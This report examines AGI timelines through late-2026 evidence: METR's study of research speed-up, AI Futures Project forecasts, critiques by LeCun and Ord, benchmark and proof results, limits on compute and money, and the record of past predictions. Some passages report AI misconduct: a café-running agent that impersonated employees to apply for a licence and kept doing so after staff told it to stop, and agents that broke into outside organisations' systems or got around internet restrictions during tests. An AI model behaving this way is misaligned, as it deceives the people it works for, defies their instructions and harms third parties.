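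Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research could plausibly be the cause. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling. By early November, its prospectus said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's study as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

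The index alone can't settle that disagreement, because its estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2 and the confidence interval extends well to either side of it. According to KSL, METR did find that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration overall. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, sets a much higher threshold for its most serious level of self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. A company working at twice its old pace would fall far short of the second condition. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

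### How the AI Futures Project turns a speed-up into dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, was already using a mathematical model of AI research when METR's study appeared. The model has three main milestones. The first is an automated coder that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which the company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The third is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

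The model links these milestones through a loop:

1. AI takes over more of the coding, so a company can carry out more experiments.
2. AI also gains "research taste", the skill of choosing useful experiments and learning from them, so each experiment produces more progress.
3. The extra progress makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute.
4. More effective compute produces AI that is better at coding and has better research taste, and the loop starts again.

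This model is a more detailed version of the feedback equation, in which the outcome depends on whether the gains from AI's research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Because nobody knows the right values for many of the quantities, the group runs the model many times with different plausible values and gets a range of dates.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then used METR's study to narrow that range. They kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In the median remaining run, a superhuman AI researcher arrived in February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

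They also tried several simpler extrapolations:

| What they extended | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, growing at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The research speed-up that comes with each extra index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

After considering all the methods, all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They put the chance of AI outperforming top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If they are right, "five to ten years" is far too long an estimate for AGI.

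Several methods give similar dates, but their agreement is weaker support than it appears because they share evidence. Three of the four methods in the table rely on Anthropic's reports about itself or on its staff's opinions of their own productivity. Only the full model accounts for how automation changes the pace of further progress, and it gives the earliest date.

The filter also treats METR's estimate almost as a known fact. Before the study, even Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. If METR was ten times as likely to report its estimate when the speed-up was really that large as when it was smaller, a 4% chance would become 29%. Reaching 50% would require the report to be 24 times as likely. The 4% may itself have been too low, since the group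 now thinks its model was wrong but isn't yet confident how. But if the model was wrong, the runs that match METR's number aren't necessarily a good guide to 2027.

### How the forecasts have moved

The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions since the spring of 2025.

| When | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August | First forecast |
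| December 2025 | Fully automated coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence around 2034 | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coding more than a year earlier than in December | Faster growth in METR's time horizons and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 | New estimates of how much AI helps researchers |
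| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

When the scenario was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and some of his co-authors expected a longer wait, so the scenario was not quite a median forecast. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

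The largest shifts in the group's forecast, one later and one earlier, had much the same cause. In December 2025 the group lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and the forecast dates moved about three years later. In November 2026 it raised that estimate, and the dates moved back to 2027. The forecasters were right to respond to new evidence, but a date that moves by years with one quantity can't be more reliable than the measurement of that quantity, and the latest measurement relies on a guess that readers can't check.

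### A faster pace or an accelerating one?

A permanent rise from 15 points a year to 29 would bring AGI closer, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion, in which the pace keeps increasing. Naam made a similar argument in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He accepted that AI had become more capable, but said its rate of improvement had not kept rising, as it should if each improvement were speeding up the next.

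METR's study came later and included models that Naam couldn't have known about, but it only partly addresses his argument. The headline figure compares average rates in two periods. It shows that Anthropic sped up, but gives little evidence of whether it was still speeding up by October. METR does say its estimate might be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased again. Its researchers also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but they changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the study and aren't confident in that conclusion.

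The historical estimates that Chan and colleagues reviewed are too uncertain to settle whether the pace will keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues wanted surveys and field experiments from inside the laboratories, but METR has supplied surveys and internal records, and no field experiments. An experiment that gave the best models to some teams and not to others would be a far better way to find out how much of the progress is due to AI.

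OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, but the gain of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's own index is not much more than half of Anthropic's recent rate. The comparison is rough because the indexes use different tests, and Anthropic may also use AI more effectively. But if agents were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should have shown some sign of it.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make it an unfair baseline. If the company's normal rate would have been 20 points a year instead of 15, the current rate is only 1.45 times normal, and attributing 80% of the excess to AI implies that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.36. A speed-up of that size would still be valuable to Anthropic, but it wouldn't support dates as early as the AI Futures Project's.

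The choice of tests could distort the result in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so scores could rise much faster than the ability to do less tidy work. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects.

The next year of scores should help show whether progress has settled at a faster pace or is still accelerating. Between October 2026 and October 2027, Anthropic's best model will gain 29 points if the company keeps its current pace, or about 42 if that pace doubles again over the year. The 13-point difference is almost a year's progress at the old rate, large enough to show up in noisy data. Deliberate delays, such as the one Anthropic has announced, would make a smaller gain harder to interpret.

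## What could keep AGI more than ten years away?

AI could keep improving quickly and still not become AGI by the end of 2036. Current methods may lack some ability that more training can't supply. Developers may run short of data, electricity, chips or money, and companies or governments may decide to slow development. Some people argue that businesses will take decades to adopt AI, which would delay its effects on the economy but not necessarily AGI itself.

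### Learning from experience

A new employee gets better at a job over several months. Language models mostly don't, because developers stop training them before release. Developers could keep training a model on each day's work, but adjusting its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to fit new material often damages what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

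Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an AI called Mona in charge. Mona hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied to the police for outdoor seating. But it sometimes forgot the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and after staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, but a human manager would probably have remembered the deadline after missing it once.

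Developers can work around the lack of continual learning with longer records, better search through those records and more frequent retraining. The lack may also matter less than people expected. AI agents became useful to programmers in the winter of 2025, although many commentators had thought that year that agents would stay unreliable until they could learn continually. Wiblin knows of no progress on continual learning that would explain the change. Agents improved because larger models with more training made fewer mistakes.

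A direct test of whether AI can learn on the job would be to give an AI and several new employees the same job for six months, then compare how much each improved. If the AI improved as much as the people, without engineers rewriting its instructions, it would be hard to argue that AI still lacked this ability.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. One of his arguments, from talks he gave in 2023, is about errors. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has the same independent chance, e, of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still right at the end is then:

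(1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance.

LeCun's argument is weak where it assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and other software can catch mistakes that they miss. In November 2026 a mathematician released a 17-million-line proof that he had produced with Anthropic's Claude. It is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An author would have to average no more than about one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing that much without one. Claude didn't have to be that accurate, because it could correct any step that Lean rejected. LeCun's argument is still good for work in which nothing catches the mistakes.

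His other main argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That is roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. Children use this visual data to learn things that people rarely write down, such as how a cup behaves when pushed off a table. A teenager who already knows all this can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

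In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed building AI around a "world model", which predicts the consequences of actions. The model would predict a simplified description of a scene rather than every pixel, since most pixels are irrelevant. The AI would plan by trying out actions in the model and choosing the sequence with the best result. In 2025, Meta, where LeCun then worked, released a system of this kind called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms could use it to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings, with success rates of 65% to 80%.

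Counting bytes probably exaggerates how much vision teaches, because most of what the eye receives is the same from one moment to the next. People born blind also grow up with ordinary human intelligence. A machine that couldn't find its way around a kitchen could still meet the definitions of AGI that cover only mental work, though not the definition of HLMI, which covers every task. LeCun's case would be much weaker if a robot running on a language model could learn to do housework in an unfamiliar home after 20 hours of practice.

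Even if LeCun is right about language models, AGI needn't be far off, because somebody could build it another way. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that develops world models, so he has a financial interest in being right.

### The AAAI survey

Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them from universities and 19% from corporate research, and appeared in the report of the society's *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*.

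The question behind the 76% was not about dates, though people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who expected a new method in 2028 and AGI in 2030 could have answered "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the report came out in March 2025, so some respondents may have thought of them as the new idea that was needed. The sample was small, and academics tend to be more sceptical than people at the leading companies.

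About half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey of October 2026 still thought a fundamental breakthrough was needed, but its questions and sample differ too much from those of earlier surveys to show whether opinion has changed.

### Reasoning about new situations

AI might do well on tests only because it has practised on similar problems. In 2025, a sceptical commenter on an article by AISafety.info, an educational site, gave chess as an example. A person who plays as well as a grandmaster must be highly intelligent, but computers have played at that level since the 1990s without having general intelligence. The commenter also cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which AI still scored well below the average person.

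The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes those puzzles, released a harder test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup the foundation uses to compare models from different companies.

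On the same day, the same Astra model also scored 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. Much of the gap between Astra and people therefore seems to have come from trouble keeping track of what it had found out, rather than an inability to work out unfamiliar rules. That fits the idea that memory is a weak point, but it also shows that good engineering can make up for much of that weakness, at least over the length of a game.

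Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose just as sharply. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6%, and it then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch released a corrected version in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But those errors can't explain why earlier models also failed on nearly all the problems without errors.

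### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved problems are a better test of originality, because their answers can't be in the training data. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that mathematicians have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026. Genewein and colleagues also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

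The most famous result is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all but the most predictable zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would reveal a lot about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code.

Mathematicians have verified the proof by computer, but they don't yet understand it. The day after the announcement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

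1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, and experts in number theory had already vetted it.
2. The code runs without errors. Dozens of people had tried it and obtained the same raw proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. The logic is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

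A checker might have a bug, but the same bug is unlikely to occur in several programs written separately, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

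Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic published a version of the proof that Claude had helped cut to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT each ran independent checks with good results. Rubinstein's 265-page explanation of the ideas still had gaps. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that no mathematician had read the short version in full when it came out.

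The lack of a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute is no reason to doubt the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for a proof that relied so heavily on AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules also require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to the same outlet's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

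It is much less clear how original the proof is. Mathematicians value "theory building", inventing concepts that explain why something is true, and many had expected the Riemann hypothesis to need new theories. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, but at first glance he thought Alpöge and Claude had used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much is new. ITHome reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

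Human guidance also makes the result harder to interpret. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then went beyond what he knew of some of the mathematics. In July, Wiblin had said he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. He would change his forecast if models began to have flashes of insight they hadn't been trained to have. A readable account of the proof may show whether Claude had one.

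### What these results do not test

The games and proofs are good evidence that AI can do more than repeat what it has seen. They provide little evidence about whether it can learn a job over six months, handle physical objects or run an organisation. A computer could check whether the AI had succeeded at each game or proof, which makes such problems well suited to reinforcement learning.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much this training improves AI at work that a computer can't check. Wiblin considers this uncertainty one of the main reasons informed people disagree about AGI. If the training helps a lot with such work, more of it could bring AI to human level at management or research strategy. If it doesn't, AI could become far better than any human mathematician but still be bad at managing a café.

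In July 2026, models still did poorly on untidy work. A new benchmark called AA-Briefcase gives them a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and colleagues who want different things. The best model, Claude Fable 5, fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. That was before Astra and the autumn's proofs. If scores on such tests now rise as quickly as they did on ARC-AGI-3, the case for a missing ability will be much weaker.

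### Data, electricity, chips and money

AI progress may also slow because developers can't keep increasing the inputs, and text could run out first. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable human writing, and expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think AI could get past this fairly smoothly by learning from its own experience, in simulations and in the real world. That already works in programming and mathematics. It is harder where nobody can easily tell good work from bad, so a shortage of text would probably hold AI back most in the areas where it is already weakest.

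Another Epoch AI study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), looked at power, chips, data and the delays in moving information between chips. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. It estimated that a single site could get one to five gigawatts by 2030. Colossus 2, which Epoch ranked in September 2026 as the largest working AI data centre, uses about 0.95 gigawatts, so one site might have room to grow up to fivefold. Developers could go further by spreading a training run across several sites.

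Chip production is harder to speed up. Wiblin says that the computing power available for AI triples every year, but that the number of machines able to print advanced chips grows by only about 20%. Better chip designs account for some of the difference. AI companies also use a growing share of the world's chips and memory, leaving less for makers of phones, computers and games consoles, but that share can't exceed 100%. Suppose that AI uses 20% of production today and that each machine's output improves by a factor of 1.5 a year. Tripling the computing power every year would then require AI's share to grow by a factor of 1.67 a year. The share would reach 100% in just over three years, after which computing power would grow by a factor of only 1.8 a year. The 20% starting share is invented, but Wiblin expects the industry to be absorbing a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by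 2030.

Scarcity is already raising prices. The cost of a given amount of computing power had fallen by around 30% a year for a decade, but between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half.

The money available for AI is limited too. The four biggest spenders planned to invest 77% more in 2026 than in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, roughly 5% of the world's output. Investors would want to see enormous revenue first. Wiblin estimates that data centres built for $600 billion have to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. In July he expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to exceed $200 billion by the end of 2026.

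These limits would slow progress but not stop it. Genewein and colleagues' growth factors multiply to give 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, or 4.5-fold if spending on hardware stops growing. If algorithms also improved twofold a year instead of threefold, because researchers had too few chips for experiments, the rate would fall to threefold. The table shows when AI would reach three levels of effective compute if the slowdown began at the end of 2029.

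| Effective compute needed, compared with today | No slowdown | Spending stops growing | Algorithms slow down too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 1 million times | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 |
| 1 billion times | 2035 | 2038 | 2042 |

In this table, limited inputs keep AGI more than ten years away only if AGI needs around a billion times today's effective compute. Nobody knows the true requirement. If chip output and spending were still growing at recent rates in 2029, even the highest requirement might be within reach by 2036.

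### Ord's case for slower progress from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow sooner. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason, given in his 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, is that reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

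Ord estimates that it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning to improve a model by as much as one GPT generation. Each generation is trained with roughly 100 times the computing power of the last, and earlier research suggested that this helps about as much as letting a model use 1,000 times as much computing power when it answers. OpenAI's published results for its first reasoning models suggest that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases to have the same effect, which means six instead of three.

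Companies could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply at first because they had been spending so little on it. Once it makes up half of their training costs, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

Ord may be too pessimistic. His estimate relies on a few published graphs from early reasoning models, and researchers may have found more efficient methods since. Companies can also return to making models bigger. Wiblin reports rumours that Anthropic's Mythos is about five times the size of the company's earlier Opus models. He had also worried that AI was improving mainly by thinking for longer and would soon cost more than human workers, but an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, changed his mind. It found that the cost of a successful AI attempt at METR's tasks has stayed at about 3% of what it costs to hire a person, even as the tasks have become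 much longer.

METR's figures for November 2026 showed no slowdown, but Ord's prediction is about 2027 and later. If time horizons are still doubling about every four months at the end of 2027, he will probably have been wrong about the timing. If progress slows to half its current speed at the start of 2027 and stays at that rate, a milestone that looked five years away will take ten.

### AI as normal technology

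Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them, each of which can only happen so fast. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. People also have good reason to be cautious in risky fields. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, spread to hundreds of American hospitals before independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

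Recent data partly support them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, a steady but not explosive increase. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match. But Wiblin calculated in July that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annual rate of 700% over six months. Customers seem to be adopting AI very fast for a few uses and slowly for most others.

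Whether slow adoption delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues separate what AI can do from whether people deploy it and whether it transforms society. DeepMind's levels and HLMI concern only what AI can do, so slow adoption doesn't affect them directly. It matters much more for definitions based on profits, such as the old one in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, and for Cotra's milestone of AI that transforms the economy. It matters a little for the Forecasting Research Institute's question, which requires a system that is on sale.

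Slow adoption could also delay the technology itself. If businesses spend less on AI, its developers will have less money for chips. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some abilities develop only through use. Self-driving cars took many years to improve because companies had to test them on real roads, gather data and expand cautiously. If most jobs are like driving, AI can't master them before employers let it try. But if AI can learn them well from simulations and written records, AGI could exist for years before it is adopted widely enough to show up in economic statistics.

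### Deliberate delay

Most forecasts that AGI will arrive soon assume that nobody will choose to slow AI down much. The AI Futures Project makes that assumption when it forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Until 2026 the assumption hardly seemed worth mentioning, because no leading company had stopped work for long.

OpenAI found that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. It stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after another agent got around its internet restrictions, and it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November it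 had released version 6.2, according to thezvi. These pauses delayed the companies by weeks or months, not years.

Deliberate delay is much more likely to push AGI more than ten years away if AGI would otherwise arrive late in that period. Someone who expects AGI at the end of 2029 thinks it needs three more years of progress at the current pace. Progress would have to average less than 30% of that pace for ten years to push AGI past the end of 2036. For someone who expects AGI at the end of 2035, a 13-month pause would be enough.

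Support for slowing AI development has grown. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing its speed. Amodei wants legal speed limits. To track the pace, OpenAI has suggested that companies publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is easy to measure, but a company could keep it steady and still make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning.

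A fixed legal limit on computing power would slow AI progress but not stop it. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a training run that needs the maximum legal amount of computing power one year will need only a third of it the next. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold AI at the same level, and they would also need a way to detect secret training runs.

A company that slows down on its own delays AGI only until a competitor catches up. In September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and the accord that six technology companies signed with him that month is voluntary. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about advanced AI, but they have not agreed to limit it. A binding agreement between the two countries, with inspections of large data centres, would be a good reason to move almost any forecast later.

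## How accurate have earlier predictions been?

AGI hasn't arrived, so every forecast that put it before now was wrong. These failures are weaker evidence against today's forecasts than they seem, because no forecast of AGI can be proved right until AGI exists. Forecasts of AI test scores and revenue can be checked sooner, and most of the recent ones were too low.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

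Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, read many early forecasts in their original context. He concluded that hopes of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people now exaggerate some of the best-known predictions from those years. The table also includes two later forecasts that are still open.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
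| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work within 20 years | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | An explosion in science, led by machines, in 1978 | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | Wrong |
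| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Open |

Simon was an economist and one of the founders of AI research. People usually cite his 20-year forecast from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. But Simon based that expectation on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at, so people could keep those jobs even if machines could do them all. His claim about what machines would be able to do still looks like a forecast of something close to AGI, and it failed.

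Minsky (1967), another founder of the field, made his forecast in *Computation*, a textbook on the theory of computing. He was looking a generation ahead, which usually means 25 to 30 years, so his forecast ran to the mid-1990s. In the preface, he warned that the methods were developing too fast for anyone to interpret the results usefully, which was a good reason not to forecast that far ahead.

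A bolder forecast that people often attribute to Minsky may be an invention. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach described watching the robot Shakey search several rooms and push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computers at the time. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled that around 1970 he had expected an intelligent system to take anywhere from four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him giving that range is from 1981.

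In 1962, Good expected the breakthrough in 16 years, but in 1970 he expected it to take another 24.

Optimists like Simon weren't typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The most optimistic group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the middle group by 2022, but the largest group could still be right.

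Some critics also did better than the optimists. In a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time would not lead to human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser finds the report largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He notes that *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also judged Dreyfus right on many points. AI researchers rarely replied to Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did.

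Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. Legg's forecast will be harder to judge. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so its failure to arrive by then would not by itself prove him wrong.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

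Famous forecasts may be famous because they were so wrong, so a fair test needs a larger sample. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, had compiled the collection by searching the literature.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint. If they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the middle answer. He left the dates unchanged for predictions of only partial AI or only superintelligence, because the collection had about as many of one as of the other.

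Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. One suggested explanation is that forecasters prefer a date about 20 years away because it makes their work seem important but is too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call this pattern weak evidence for such a preference; a third of the predictions falling within a ten-year range isn't very surprising. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 forecasters named a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

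It is more worrying that experts' predictions were spread over time in almost the same way as non-experts'. The experts also often disagreed with one another by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala had expected something like this from research on expert judgement. People become good at prediction when they repeat similar tasks and soon find out whether they were right, but nobody forecasting AGI has had that feedback.

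They also distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from progress that needs new insights. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone could estimate when it would be proved. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later. Forecasters who rely on growing computing power assume that AGI is a matter of grind, and Armstrong and Sotala object that these forecasters often don't argue for that assumption.

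The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same pattern of waiting times as the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala thought recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, three of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year predictions. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although those make up only a third of all the predictions. Predictions of a short wait fail sooner, so they should make up a larger share of the failures than of the whole collection. If the failures have the same mix of short and long predictions as the whole collection,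 people must have changed how far ahead they predict.

### Why AGI researchers expect AGI sooner

According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that weren't really about general AI. It then added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. For each person, it recorded the year by which they seemed to think AI more likely than not, instead of taking a midpoint.

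Predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times. But the six made before 1980 all gave waiting times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being above or below the median, all six would be below it only once in 64 times, so the earliest forecasters were probably unusually optimistic.

Among more recent forecasters, the largest differences were between professions:

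| Predictions made since 2000 | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | About 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the predicted dates of AGI researchers and other AI researchers differed by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and by at least 60 years among the least optimistic. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher.

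Grace offers three explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. They may know more about the subject, in which case others should listen to them. Or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose a career in it. She finds it hard to believe that this last effect plays no part, but she couldn't tell from the data how much each explanation matters. These explanations could also apply to the leaders of today's AI companies. The median of 2033 will soon provide a rough test, though it comes from only 13 people.

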